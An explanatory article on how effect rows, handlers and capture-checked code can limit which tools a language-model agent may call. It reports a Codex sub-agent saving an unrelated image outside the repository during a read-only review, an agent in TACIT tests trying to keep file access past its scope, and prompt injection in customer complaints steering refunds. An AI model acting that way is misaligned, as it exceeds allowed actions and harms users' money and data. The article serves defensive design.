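# Effect Systems and Behavioural Types for Limiting What Software Agents Do

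## What can a type say about a program's actions in the world?

In programming, a type describes a piece of code in a way that a compiler can check before the code runs. The type of a function usually covers what goes in and what comes out. For example, a function of type `Diff → Review` accepts a set of changes to some source files (a diff) and returns a review of them. An effect system adds what the function may do as it runs, such as reading a file, sending a message or paying out money. A behavioural type describes how a component may act over time, for instance the order in which it must take those actions. Computer scientists developed both techniques for ordinary software, with effect systems dating from the 1980s. Researchers now apply them to agents, which are programs that let a language model choose some of their actions in the outside world.

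An ordinary type can omit some of a program's actions, as a bug report about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, illustrates. Codex can start sub-agents, which do their own model and tool work and return their results; OpenAI's documentation page *Subagents* uses code review as the sample task. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of a sub-agent that was assigned a read-only review of a staged diff (changes waiting for the next commit). The sub-agent called an image generator and saved an unrelated picture outside the repository. A check of the repository's files would have found nothing wrong, because they had not changed. This is a single community report, which cannot show how common such incidents are, and a contributor to the project attributed it to the model's behaviour. Seen as a function, the sub-agent takes a diff and returns a review, and that type is accurate even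 though it does not include saving the picture.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a different kind of safeguard in Codex. Users can switch to a read-only mode, and Codex asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace. It can also ask before a call to a connected app if the tool advertises side effects. These checks happen during the run, one call at a time, and the check on app tools depends on the tools being labelled accurately. If the sub-agent's type included an effect, anyone building the sub-agent into a larger program could see that effect before running anything.

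### Requests, hosts and traces

A language model can only produce output. To act, it writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format that names an operation and gives its arguments. The host, the trusted software around the model, reads the request and either carries it out or declines it. A limit can be applied between the request and the action.

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. Its host offers four operations:

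```
lookup  : OrderId → Order               read an order
confirm : Question → Bool               ask the customer for a yes
refund  : (OrderId, Amount) → Receipt   pay money back
email   : (Address, Text) → Unit        send a message outside the shop
```

`Bool` is the type of a yes-or-no result, and `Unit` is the type of a result that carries no information. Each operation is an effect, something a computation does other than return a value. The agent's trace is the sequence of operations it requests in one run. A routine refund might produce the trace `lookup`, `confirm`, `refund`.

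A trace can show only the actions its vocabulary covers. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) imagine an agent whose log records only reading and sending email. If the agent reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a reply, the log doesn't show the leak. One partial remedy they suggest is to forbid any action the vocabulary leaves out.

A policy also has to define what counts as an event and when it happens, because two logs of the same run can give different verdicts. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a resource twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires a resource, then delegates work on it to a sub-agent, which acquires it too. If the log records the parent's release before the sub-agent starts, the run satisfies the rule. If it records the release after the sub-agent finishes, the run breaks the rule.

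### Where effect systems came from

Effect systems began as a way to help compilers. Gifford and Lucassen introduced the idea in *Integrating Functional and Imperative Programming* (1986), and Lucassen's MIT doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), gives the fullest early account of the problem. In a purely functional program, an expression always gives the same value, so a compiler may reorder two calls, run them at the same time, or keep a result and reuse it. Side effects can make this unsafe. If one expression may write to a memory location that another may read or write, swapping the two can change the answer. The compiler therefore has to find out which parts of a program have side effects and what they affect.

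The standard methods estimated a procedure's effects by mapping which procedures call which. Lucassen objected that they needed the complete map in advance. Nobody can draw that map in general for a language where procedures are values, which a program can store, return and pass to other procedures. Lucassen proposed verifying effects instead of estimating them. The programmer declares a procedure's effect, and the compiler works out the effect of the body and compares it with the declaration. The compiler also attaches the declaration to the procedure's type, so it stays with the procedure wherever the procedure goes. Lucassen calls such an effect latent because it occurs each time the procedure is called, not when it is defined.

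An effect in the thesis has a sort (allocate, read or write) and a region, which is a named set of memory locations. Code that increments a number in region ρ has the effect {READ ρ, WRITE ρ}. The 1986 paper used a small, fixed set of effect classes, but the thesis allows infinitely many. It also allows a procedure's effect to depend on the effect of a procedure it receives as an argument. Lucassen and Gifford (1988) then presented the polymorphic form of the idea in *Polymorphic Effect Systems* at the Symposium on Principles of Programming Languages.

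The declarations are less work than they may sound. Talpin and Jouvelot, in *Polymorphic type region and effect inference*, study how a compiler can reconstruct types and effects automatically. Many programmers already use a simple effect system without calling it one. Wadler and Thiemann, in *The marriage of effects and monads*, give the example of Java, where each method lists the exceptions it might raise.

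Effects need not describe memory operations. The same method works if `lookup` replaces READ ρ and `refund` replaces WRITE ρ. Lucassen started from the problem that a compiler could not determine which procedure a variable would hold at run time. An agent's developer has a similar problem, because they cannot determine which tool the model will call. According to Tan and colleagues, present-day agent frameworks keep tools in callbacks and in registries that can change, so a caller cannot work out from parameter and return types what a workflow may do. A wrong effect used to result in a faulty optimisation, but it can now lead the shop's agent to pay the wrong person.

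### Checking before the run and during it

Static checking examines the text of a program before it runs, and its verdict covers every possible run. Run-time checking examines each request as it arrives. The static kind has to pay for its reach with some imprecision, as this line of the shop's program illustrates:

```
if order.damaged then refund(id, amount) else email(customer, apology)
```

No checker can work out in general which branch a run will take, and the answer may differ between runs. Lucassen considers the same case and decides that effects may not depend on run-time values. The effect of the line is therefore {refund, email}, although no run does both. This is an over-approximation, an upper bound on what the code may do. The code never requests an operation outside the bound, but the bound may include operations that no run requests. A checker of this kind will therefore sometimes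 reject a harmless program.

Effects over-approximate most when a model picks the action. The model's reply acts as the condition, and every available tool is a branch. If the model may call any of the four operations at a step, that step's effect includes all four, whatever the prompt says. The way to tighten the bound is to offer the model fewer tools. The Codex reviewer had access to an image generator, so an accurate effect would have had to include writing a file, and a declaration that it only reads would have failed the check.

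Plain static effects like these also don't specify an operation's arguments. The name `refund` in a type covers both a $40 payment and a $4,000 one. A run-time check can use the actual amount to refuse a $4,000 refund on a $40 order, but it may come late, perhaps after the agent has emailed the customer to promise the money. The two kinds of check therefore complement each other fairly well, and most serious designs for agents need some of each.

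A type system is sound if every run of a program that the checker accepts stays within the effects listed in the program's type. Without a soundness theorem, there is no guarantee that those effects are an upper bound on what the program does. Lucassen states such a theorem for his language and outlines the proofs, but admits that they are not always rigorous. Wadler and Thiemann prove soundness for a small calculus with reads and writes.

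A soundness theorem concerns a mathematical model of the program. It carries over to a real system on the condition that every outside action goes through the checked interface, which security engineers call complete mediation. If the shop's agent had a command shell with network access as a fifth tool, it could send a message through the shell without ever requesting `email`. Tan and colleagues' theorems assume complete mediation, and also that the host's own operations have no effects beyond those they report. If the shop's `lookup` forwarded each order to an advertising partner without reporting it, every proof about the agent would still hold even though the customer's data had leaked. A type-checker cannot establish that these assumptions are true, because that depends on how carefully somebody built the host.

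### What there is to check in an agent

Barke and Murali describe an agent's program as scattered over prompts, tools, memories, plans and workflows, some of which the agent may revise while it works. A compiler therefore has no single program text to read, and type-checking can cover only part of the program. It helps to separate three things.

The workflow is the code around the model that determines when to call it, which tools to offer it and what to do with the reply. People write this code before the agent starts, so a compiler can check it like any other program.

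Some agents act by having the model write a short program and then executing it. The program is written during the agent's run, but it is complete before its first line executes, so a type-checker can examine it first. If the type-checker rejects the program, the model can try again.

Many agents, however, choose their calls one at a time. The model requests an operation and reads the result before choosing the next. The later calls do not exist yet, so there is no text to check in advance, and the host has to judge each request as it happens. The workflow's type still partly constrains these calls, because the workflow fixes which tools the model can request, but the model can choose freely among them. The Codex picture is an example of this. According to *ETAS*, the sub-agent called a tool it could reach during a task that gave it no reason to.

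Tan and colleagues try to cover all of this in one language. Their compiler checks workflows and rechecks revised versions of an agent's code before they run. It also generates code that compares each tool call a model proposes with a list of permitted tools.

### Three policies for the shop

Suppose that the shop's workflow has two steps. In the summarising step, the model reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and writes a short summary. In the resolving step, it settles the complaint, with a refund if one is due. The shop wants three policies:

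- The summarising step may only look up orders.
- No refund may come before a confirmation.
- Each refund needs a confirmation of its own.

Rules much like these already appear in work on agent reliability. Barke and Murali compiled a table of specifications, one of which requires an agent to authenticate the customer before retrieving the order. Another requires a confirmation token to match an earlier request and be used only once. They mark both as typical of what they found in the literature.

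The two refund policies differ in whether one confirmation can cover more than one refund. The trace `lookup, refund, confirm` breaks both. The trace `lookup, confirm, refund, refund` satisfies the rule about order, because a confirmation comes before every refund, but the customer confirmed only the first refund. To catch the second, a checker has to track whether an earlier refund has already used up the confirmation.

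The agent calls `confirm` to ask for the customer's approval, which the customer may refuse. A trace that records only the names of operations contains `confirm` either way, so a rule about names can guarantee that the agent asked but not that the customer agreed. In an ordinary workflow, the programmer handles this with an `if` on the answer. To provide the same protection, a type would have to make the permitted next action depend on the reply.

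The limit on the summarising step is simpler because the order and number of actions don't matter. The complaint comes from a stranger and may contain instructions meant to steer the model towards issuing a refund or sending an email. The shop wants to prevent both during this step, however the model interprets the text, and a list of allowed actions containing only `lookup` is enough to express that.

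## How does an effect row limit which actions a program can request?

The summarising step may only look up orders. A compiler can enforce this rule by working out which operations the step's code may request and comparing them with the allowed list, {lookup}. The list of operations the code may request is called its effect row, and it is part of the code's type.

Type theorists write the outcome of such a calculation as a judgment. Leijen (2014), in *Koka*, uses this form:

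```
Γ ⊢ e : τ | ε
```

Γ lists the variables in scope with their types. Given those variables, the expression e produces a result of type τ, and running it requests no operation outside the row ε. For example, if `id` has type `OrderId`, then `lookup(id)` has type `Order` and row {lookup}. Koka is a programming language that Leijen built at Microsoft Research to show side effects in function types.

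### From one request to a whole program

The checker works outwards from the smallest expressions, with one rule for each way of building a program. The rules below are from ETAS, Tan and colleagues' language for agents, and show only the parts that deal with rows. In each rule, the judgments above the line are conditions and the judgment below it is the conclusion. v and f stand for finished values, which request nothing, so their judgments leave out the empty row.

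```
request    op : σ → τ      Γ ⊢ v : σ
           ─────────────────────────
           Γ ⊢ op(v) : τ | {op}

sequence   Γ ⊢ e₁ : σ | ε₁      Γ, x : σ ⊢ e₂ : τ | ε₂
           ───────────────────────────────────────────
           Γ ⊢ let x = e₁ in e₂ : τ | ε₁ ∪ ε₂

branch     Γ ⊢ v : Bool     Γ ⊢ e₁ : τ | ε₁     Γ ⊢ e₂ : τ | ε₂
           ────────────────────────────────────────────────────
           Γ ⊢ if v then e₁ else e₂ : τ | ε₁ ∪ ε₂

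define     Γ, x : σ ⊢ e : τ | ε
           ──────────────────────────────
           Γ ⊢ fun x → e : σ → τ ! ε | {}

call       Γ ⊢ f : σ → τ ! ε      Γ ⊢ v : σ
           ────────────────────────────────
           Γ ⊢ f(v) : τ | ε
```

Each request adds its name to the row. The row for a sequence is the union of its parts' rows because both parts run. The row for a branch is also the union of its two sides' rows, although only one side runs.

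Here is a function that settles a complaint. The symbol `()` is the only value of type `Unit`.

```
settle = fun order →
  let yes = confirm("Refund this order?") in
  if yes then (let r = refund(order.id, order.price) in ()) else ()
```

Working from the inside, the refund has row {refund} and `()` has the empty row, so the two sides of the `if` together have row {refund}. The question before it adds {confirm}. The body therefore has row {confirm, refund}, and the function has this type:

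```
settle : Order → Unit ! {confirm, refund}
```

The row after the exclamation mark is Lucassen's latent effect. The rule for defining a function records the body's row in the function's type, and the rule for calling a function includes that row in the call's effects.

The type has to carry the row because the checker may have only a variable and its type to check at a call. Suppose that `settle` had the plain type `Order → Unit`. A workflow could store it in a variable named `format` and pass it to the summarising step, which then calls `format(order)`. The call would seem to request nothing, so the step would pass the check even though it could pay out money. Counting the refund where the programmer defined `settle` would not help, because the refund runs only when the summarising step calls the function. With the row in the type, the checker finds {confirm, refund} at the call and rejects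 the step.

A checker compares a row with a limit by testing whether every operation in the row is also in the limit. Code with a small row can safely replace code with a larger one, so the checker may widen a row where necessary. In *An Effect System for Algebraic Effects and Handlers*, Bauer and Pretnar (2013) describe the poisoning problem, which arises when a checker can give each function only one row. If a program chooses between a harmless function and one that writes output, both need a common type, so the checker has to list the write in the harmless function's type as well. Every other use of the harmless function then appears to write output. Bauer and Pretnar solve this with subtyping, which lets the function keep its empty row and widens the row only at the point of choice.

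### Actions that the programmer hasn't seen yet

The author of a library function often cannot list its operations, because they depend on what somebody else passes in. Take a function that applies some action to every order in a list:

```
forEach : (List Order, Order → Unit ! μ) → Unit ! μ
```

The row variable μ stands for the action's row, and the type holds for every choice of μ. `forEach` itself requests nothing, so its row is the same as the action's. Koka's `map`, which transforms each item of a list, has the same kind of type.

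Suppose the shop adds a step that writes to customers whose parcels are late, with the limit {lookup, email}. By mistake, a developer gives it an action that pays each customer back:

```
payBack = fun order → let r = refund(order.id, order.price) in ()

payBack                       : Order → Unit ! {refund}
so μ                          = {refund}
forEach(lateOrders, payBack)  : Unit | {refund}
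limit                           {lookup, email}
```

The checker rejects the step because `refund` is not in the limit. It needs neither the body of `forEach` nor the number of late parcels to do this, and it would reject the step even if the list were empty on every run. If the action only emails the customer, μ is {email} and the step passes.

A row can also combine names with a variable. The row {lookup | μ} contains `lookup` and whatever μ stands for. Leijen calls a row with a variable open and a row without one closed. A row that sets a limit has to be closed, because the variable in an open row could stand for anything. In Leijen's example, a programmer writes a web application as a single program, and the compiler splits it between a server and a browser. The browser's part has a closed row that allows it only to change the page and to run without end. If it calls a library function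 that writes to the server's log, the compiler rejects the program.

### How a compiler infers the rows

Few programmers would use rows if they had to write one for every function, so the compiler should be able to infer them. This is difficult for functions that combine the effects of several arguments. Leijen finds that if such a row is written as a union, μ₁ ∪ μ₂, inference produces equations like μ₁ ∪ μ₂ = μ₃ ∪ μ₄, which have no unique solution. An earlier version of Koka used inequalities between rows, but these often became complex in practice. Leijen also warns that this approach can make inference undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

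Koka now uses rows that end in a variable and solves them by unification, a procedure that finds values for the variables that make two types equal. Consider a version of `forEach` that takes order numbers and looks up each order itself:

```
forEachId : (List OrderId, Order → Unit ! {lookup | μ})
            → Unit ! {lookup | μ}
```

This type accepts an action that doesn't look up orders, because Koka infers an open row for the action as well. For `payBack`, that row is {refund | μ₁}. To match it with {lookup | μ}, the compiler sets μ₁ to {lookup | μ₂} and μ to {refund | μ₂}. Both rows are then {lookup, refund | μ₂}, since the order of the names in a row makes no difference. The call can look up orders and pay refunds, and its row lists both.

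Unifying {lookup | μ} with the closed row {lookup} raises another problem. If rows were ordinary sets, μ could be either empty or {lookup}, and the compiler would have to pick one arbitrarily. Koka avoids this by allowing duplicate labels and treating {lookup, lookup} as different from {lookup}, so the only solution is an empty μ. But duplicate labels do not count how often the code uses an operation. Code that pays two refunds one after the other still has the row {refund}.

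Leijen reports that the resulting algorithm finds the most general type of every expression that has one. In a complete Markdown converter, the Koka compiler inferred that almost all functions had no effects and that only a handful of driver functions did things like read files. The converter is Leijen's own sample program, so it is weak evidence about other people's code, but it illustrates how a reviewer can use the types to find the few functions that interact with the outside world.

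Instead of rows, some effect systems use capture sets, which list the capabilities a piece of code holds. *Rows and Capabilities as Modal Effects* (Tang and Lindley, 2026) translates row-based and capability-based systems into one framework and shows that the translations preserve types and behaviour.

### Intercepting a request

A program can intercept some of its requests with a handler instead of sending them all to the host. The theory behind handlers starts with Gordon Plotkin and John Power, who from 2001 described effects as algebraic operations. *What is algebraic about algebraic effects and handlers?* (2018) explains this approach. An algebraic operation has an argument type and a result type, as `lookup` does. Each request comes with a continuation, which is the rest of the program, suspended until the result arrives. In Bauer and Pretnar's language, Eff, an operation performs no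 effect by itself. The program stops at the request, and a handler determines what happens next.

According to *Fibred Computational Effects* (2017), Plotkin and Matija Pretnar introduced these handlers as a generalisation of exception handlers. They developed them in *Handling Algebraic Effects* (2013). An exception handler catches an error and abandons the code that raised it. An effect handler also receives the continuation, so it can supply a result and resume the code.

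Suppose the shop wants an outside accountant to make all the payments. It can run `settle` inside this handler:

```
viaAccountant = handler {
  refund(id, amount), k →
    let u = email(accountant, describe(id, amount)) in k(pending)
}

handle settle(order) with viaAccountant
```

Here `k` is the continuation, `describe` turns the order number and amount into text without requesting anything, and `pending` is a provisional receipt. `settle` first requests `confirm`. The handler has no clause for `confirm`, so the request passes outwards to the host, and the handler stays in place around the rest of the run. If the customer agrees, `settle` requests `refund`. The handler's clause for `refund` emails the accountant and calls `k(pending)`, and `settle` continues as though the payment had gone through. The host carries out `confirm` and `email` but never receives a request for `refund`.

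The typing rule for handlers follows the same steps. Let H be the operations that the handler h intercepts, and let ε_h be the row of its clauses:

```
Γ ⊢ e : τ | ε      h intercepts H and its clauses have row ε_h
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
Γ ⊢ handle e with h : τ | (ε \ H) ∪ ε_h
```

The expression ε \ H means ε without the operations in H. In the example, the rule gives ({confirm, refund} \ {refund}) ∪ {email}, which is {confirm, email}. If the clause paid small refunds directly, ε_h would contain `refund`, and so would the resulting row, because a clause runs outside its own handler and its requests go outside that handler too.

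Koka allows duplicate labels in an effect row, which lets it track exceptions thrown by an exception handler. Its `catch` function runs an action and passes any exception to a second function. If the second function can also throw exceptions, the action's row contains the exception label twice. `catch` removes one copy, and the other stays in the row, so the caller can see that an exception is still possible.

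Bauer and Pretnar's effect system for Eff removes an operation from the row only when the handler is certain to intercept it. An Eff program can have several instances of an effect, such as two payment accounts. If the program chooses which account to handle while it is running, the checker cannot determine which account's refunds the handler will intercept, so it keeps both accounts' refunds in the row. The row may therefore include an operation that never gets past the handler, but it won't leave out one that does.

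A row lists the requests that can escape from a piece of code. The row {confirm, email} does not show that `settle` tried to pay a refund, so Tan and colleagues list intercepted requests in a separate summary beside the row.

### What can reach the host

Bauer and Pretnar prove progress and preservation for their effect system. Progress means that a well-typed program with a given row has finished, can take another step, or has stopped to request an operation in that row. Preservation means that taking a step never changes the program's type or row.

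If the summarising step has the row {lookup}, these properties together guarantee that it keeps that row however long it runs, so any request it stops to make must be for `lookup`. The typing rule for requests checks the continuation against the same row, so the guarantee also covers every request made after the host replies with an order. Bauer and Pretnar checked the proof with Twelf, a program for writing and verifying proofs.

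In Eff, any request that no handler in the program intercepts goes to a built-in top-level handler, which deals with the outside environment. An agent's host has the same role. Soundness therefore guarantees that the host never receives a request for an operation missing from the top-level row. A complaint may trick the model into attempting a refund, but no refund request leaves the summarising step.

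An effect row limits the model's choices only if the type system includes those choices in the row. ETAS does this by giving each tool's signature a row and having each agent's declaration name the tools its model may call. In Tan and colleagues' main example, a code reviewer has a single tool, which reads source files, and the reviewer's row contains only the operation for reading the repository.

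Other languages have similar theorems. Leijen proves that a Koka expression without the exception label in its row never ends in an uncaught exception, though it may throw and catch exceptions internally. Koka also has a label for code that may run forever, and Leijen proves that an expression without it always finishes. In *Monadic type-and-effect soundness*, Dagnino, Giannini and Zucca (2025) prove in general that progress and preservation imply soundness, so a language designer who establishes those two properties within their framework does not have to prove that step again.

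Bauer and Pretnar leave the built-in handlers out of the language for which they prove safety, so their theorem covers a program only until it hands over a request. *Runners in action* (Ahman and Bauer, 2019) extends the theory with runners, which model external resources at the top level. Its calculus guarantees that clean-up code runs and that a program uses its resources linearly, without copying or discarding them, though a runner is still only a model of a host.

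In ETAS, the run-time system checks again that an operation is in the row before the host carries it out. It also applies a rule in the host that can depend on the actual arguments and the history of the run. If either check fails, the program stops with an error and the host does not perform the operation. Repeating the row check could catch a request that a compiler bug had let through.

### Forbidding one action and allowing the rest

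A closed row has to name everything it permits. That suits the summarising step, which needs very little, but it is awkward for general-purpose code. Suppose the shop has a function `retry` that runs an action again if it fails. If a refund went through but its receipt was lost, `retry` would pay the customer twice. The function's author therefore wants it to accept any action except one that can request `refund`. Leijen acknowledges that Koka can only do this by listing all the allowed effects, which makes the code less modular because the list needs updating whenever the shop adds an operation.

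Lutze, Madsen and colleagues (2023), in *With or Without You*, address this with effect exclusion, which they added to the programming language Flix. Their system extends rows with union, intersection and complement, so a type can subtract an effect from a variable:

```
retry : (Unit → τ ! (μ − refund)) → τ ! (μ − refund)
```

If a developer passes in an action with the row {refund}, the checker rejects the call because no μ leaves {refund} once `refund` is removed. An action that looks up an order or sends an email passes. Lutze and colleagues prove progress and preservation, and that no program performs an effect that its type excludes.

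The researchers also looked for evidence that programmers need effect exclusion, and found 59 fragments of open-source code that rely on it to be correct. According to the accompanying software release, *With or Without You Programming with Effect Exclusion* (2023), comments in these fragments indicated the need. For each fragment, the researchers wrote a Flix version that the compiler can check. The fragments show that the need is real but not how common it is, because the researchers went looking for them.

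*Qualified Types with Boolean Algebras* (Lee, Starup and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduler that keeps a queue of tasks to run later. A task that waits for keyboard input could hold up all the others, so the scheduler's type excludes the effect `Block`. When a program tries to queue a task that reads a line from the console, the compiler reports that it cannot match `Block` with a row that excludes it.

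The 2023 system could also be too strict because it had no general way to widen a row. If the first task in the queue read the user's name and the second read the clock, the compiler rejected the second because its effects differed from those of the first. Lee and colleagues added a limited form of widening that still allows inference, which let them remove all 47 manual effect widenings from Flix's standard library. They also proved their underlying calculus sound in the proof assistant Rocq.

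For an agent that reads messages from strangers, a closed list is usually the safer limit. Suppose the shop adds an operation `giftCard`, which sends a customer store credit. A step that may do anything except `refund` could then use `giftCard` to give away money, but a step limited to {lookup} could not. Exclusion works better for functions like `retry`, whose author knows of one danger and has no reason to restrict anything else.

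### Two programs with the same row

The shop's other two policies are that no refund may come before a confirmation and that each refund needs a confirmation of its own. A row can express neither of them. The function `settle` asks before it pays. This one pays before it asks:

```
settleLate = fun order →
  let r   = refund(order.id, order.price) in
  let yes = confirm("We have refunded this order. Is that all right?") in ()
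```

Its body has the row {refund} ∪ {confirm}, which is the same set as {confirm} ∪ {refund}. Both functions therefore have the type `Order → Unit ! {confirm, refund}`, and any limit that accepts one accepts the other. Tan and colleagues point out the same weakness in their code-review workflow, where an edit that applies a patch before requesting approval leaves every type and row unchanged. To tell the two functions apart, a type system has to preserve the order of effects when it combines them, as the sequential effect systems studied in *Sequential Effect Systems with Control Operators* (2018) do.

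The row does not record repetition either, for a similar reason. The union of {refund} with itself is {refund}, so a version of `settle` that pays twice after one confirmation has the same type as the original. The row also omits arguments and replies, so the type would not change if a developer changed `settle` to pay whatever the customer answered. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) defines safe tool use partly by conditions that a row cannot express, including that every destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed.

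## What happens when an agent must write its actions as type-checked code?

The effect rows described so far limit code that a programmer wrote before the agent started. A compiler can also check the short programs that some agents write as they work. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). The model must write its actions as Scala 3 code, which runs only if the compiler accepts it. TACIT limits this code with capabilities instead of rows.

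### Permissions as values

A capability is a value that a program must hold in order to perform an action. Odersky and colleagues trace the idea to Dennis and Van Horn, who described capabilities in 1966 as unforgeable tokens. In the later object-capability model, capabilities are ordinary objects in a program. Code needs a file's object to write to that file, and it can get the object only from code that already has it. Likewise, code that never receives the shop's payment object cannot make payments.

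However, a function can carry a capability inside it. In this Scala function, `f` is a file:

```
val save = (s: String) => f.write(s)
```

Code that receives `save` can write to the file without receiving `f` itself. `save` is a closure, a function that keeps a value from its surroundings, and programmers say that it captures `f`. As with `settle`, a plain type such as `String → Unit` would leave out the fact that calling the function writes to the file.

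Scala 3's capture checker adds the missing information:

```
save : String ->{f} Unit
```

The names in braces are the capture set, which lists every capability the function may retain. Other values can have capture sets too. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a logger of type `Logger^{f, console}`, which writes to a file `f` and to the console. Code that may use `f` and `console` may also use the logger, since the logger gives it no further powers.

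A function with an empty capture set is pure, and its type has a thin arrow, as in `String -> Unit`. It can compute with its argument but cannot write, send or print anything. The thick arrow in `String => Unit` means the function may capture any capability. As with rows, code with a smaller capture set can replace code with a larger one but not the reverse, so the compiler rejects `save` wherever a program requires a pure function.

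Capabilities can also be temporary. This function gives a block of code access to one folder:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)(block: FileSystem^ => T): T
```

It creates a file-system capability, passes it to the block and invalidates it when the block finishes. The mark `^` means that the compiler tracks the capability, and `T` is the type of the block's result. An agent might try to keep its access by returning a closure:

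```
val later = requestFileSystem("/shop") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("orders.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The closure captures `fs`, so its type mentions `fs`. But `T` has to make sense outside the block, where `fs` does not exist. No choice of `T` fits, so the compiler rejects the program. Hiding `fs` in a list or an outside variable fails for the same reason. In Odersky and colleagues' tests, an agent tried to return a list of file handles from a block like this one. The compiler rejected the code because each handle captured the file system it came from. Xu and colleagues proved that their underlying calculus is sound and prevents such escapes, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

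### Capture sets compared with effect rows

If the shop represents its customer channel and its payment account as the capabilities `customer` and `payments`, the function `settle` from the previous section has this type:

```
settle : Order ->{customer, payments} Unit
```

This resembles `Order → Unit ! {confirm, refund}`. Like a row, a capture set doesn't record the sequence of operations or whether they repeat. However, it lists particular values rather than operation names. If the shop had two payment accounts, a row containing `refund` would cover both, but a capture set could include only one.

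Tang and Lindley make the comparison precise by translating two small languages into a common framework. One is the core of Koka, which uses rows, and the other is the core of Effekt, a research language that uses capabilities. In the framework, an ordinary function type doesn't mention effects. Separate markers called modalities control which effects are available. An absolute modality, written [E], makes only the effects in the list E available, regardless of what the surrounding code may do. A relative modality, written ⟨D⟩, adds the effects in D to those the surrounding code may use.

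Tang and Lindley translate a Koka function with row E into an ordinary function under the absolute modality [E], so it can use only the effects in its row. They translate an Effekt function with a relative modality, so it can use any capability available around it. An Effekt program must box such a function before returning or storing it. Boxing turns the function into an ordinary value with a list of its capabilities, and the translation of a boxed function has an absolute modality. Effekt therefore needs an explicit list mainly when a function may leave the scope of its capabilities.

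The translation also shows why capability systems need fewer effect variables. With rows, `forEach` needed the variable μ to stand for its action's effects. When Tang and Lindley translate an Effekt function that takes a function as an argument, the result contains such a variable, although the programmer never wrote one.

Scala has a similar advantage. Its standard `map` function for lists keeps its old signature under capture checking, because the thick arrow already allows its argument to capture anything. When a result retains an argument's capabilities, the argument's name can serve as the label. For example, a function that takes an operation `f` and returns an iterator that repeatedly calls `f` can give the iterator the capture set `{f}`.

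Scala has a large body of existing code, so a new checker should require few changes to it. Xu and colleagues moved Scala's collections library, about 30,000 lines, to capture checking. They changed less than 5% of the lines, and almost 90% of the function signatures stayed the same. An earlier version of the checker could not handle many generic containers, such as a set of tasks that each hold capabilities, because it could not name the capabilities inside. Xu and colleagues added names for them. A program that only checks whether a list of functions is empty still counts as pure, but if it takes a function out and calls it, the capabilities appear in the program's type.

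### Restricting capabilities by kind

A capture set names individual capabilities, which makes it hard to refer to a whole category, such as everything that can spend money. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities*, solve this with classifiers, which are tags arranged in a tree. The shop could define one for payments:

```
trait Payment extends Classifier, SharedCapability
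class RefundDesk extends Payment
class GiftCards  extends Payment

def retry[T](action: () ->{any.except[Payment]} T): T
```

`SharedCapability` is a built-in tag higher in the tree, and `any` stands for an arbitrary capability. The filter `.except[Payment]` removes every capability tagged with `Payment` or any tag below it in the tree. `retry` therefore accepts an action that looks up an order and rejects one that pays a refund.

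This also covers the shop's gift cards, which a rule that excluded only `refund` missed. If a developer adds gift cards later and tags them as payments, `retry` rejects them without any change to its type. The protection depends on the developer choosing the right tag.

Pham and colleagues developed classifiers because two types in Scala's standard library needed them. `Try` runs some code and stores either its result or the exception it threw. It doesn't retain the files that the code used, but it may throw the exception again later, so it should retain only the capabilities needed to throw it. The opposite filter, `.only`, expresses this. `Future` may run code on another thread, so it must exclude capabilities that work only on the original thread.

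Filters can also apply to a single capability. In one example from a Google Cloud library, a function receives a database transaction and must not commit it or roll it back. A Flix version by Lutze and colleagues forbids all commits and rollbacks, whereas the Scala version forbids them only for this transaction. Pham and colleagues reproduced all 59 code fragments that Lutze's team had collected.

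If two tags are on different branches of the tree, no capability can have both, whatever tags other developers add later. The drawback is that a capability cannot belong to two sibling categories, such as readable and serialisable. Classifiers also cannot express that two unknown capture sets have nothing in common, which Flix can. Pham and colleagues used Lean to prove their calculus safe. With classifiers and some accompanying changes, the share of the standard library compiled under capture checking rose from 66.7% to 81.7%.

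### What TACIT trusts

TACIT's main protection comes from the simplest case, the empty capture set. TACIT is a server that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, so existing agents such as Claude Code can use it without modification. The agent sends Scala code as the argument of a tool call. If the compiler accepts the code, TACIT runs it and returns the output. Otherwise, it returns the compiler's error message and the agent can try again.

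The code reaches files, other programs and the network through a library supplied with TACIT. This library acts as the host, and complete mediation requires that the code cannot bypass it.

Odersky and colleagues distrust the cloud-hosted model that runs the agent, all the code it writes and everything it reads from outside. They assume the model may cooperate fully with an attacker. They trust the compiler, the library, the software that executes the code and, optionally, a second model that runs locally.

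TACIT has to handle two kinds of attack. The agent's model may try to send private data somewhere it should not go, including into its own conversation, which the model's provider may be able to read. Text from a stranger may also contain instructions that redirect the agent, which is known as prompt injection. Under TACIT, a model can still follow such instructions, but any code it writes as a result must pass the type-checker.

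Ordinary Scala has ways around capture checking. For example, a cast makes the compiler treat a value as having another type, so an agent could cast `save` to a pure function and erase the record of the file it captures. TACIT therefore compiles agents' code in safe mode, which forbids unchecked casts, reflection (inspecting and using parts of a program indirectly while it runs) and annotations that switch off checks. Safe mode also tracks changes to variables, because otherwise an agent could use a function that looked pure to copy a secret into a variable outside it.

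Library code sometimes needs the forbidden features for harmless reasons. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache, which changes memory only to avoid repeating a calculation. A programmer can mark such code as safe, but must then verify that it is, because the compiler accepts the mark without checking it.

An exception's message could reveal a secret, but forbidding exceptions would be impractical because even dividing by zero can throw one. TACIT instead catches exceptions at run time and turns them into ordinary values that it can protect like any others.

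Other limits also apply only at run time. The compiler can keep a file-system capability inside its block, but it cannot determine every path the code will compute, so the library checks each path and refuses any outside the requested folder. The library also limits network access to a list of hosts and program execution to a list of commands, but the type-checker cannot control what those programs do.

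### Data that the agent can process but not read

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a private file and to contact the cloud model that runs it. Each action is legitimate, but sending the file's contents to the model would be a leak. Odersky and colleagues point out that a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, would permit both actions without tracking whether data from the file reaches the model.

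TACIT's library deals with this by returning the contents of designated private files in a wrapper called `Classified`. Its most important method is `map`:

```
def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

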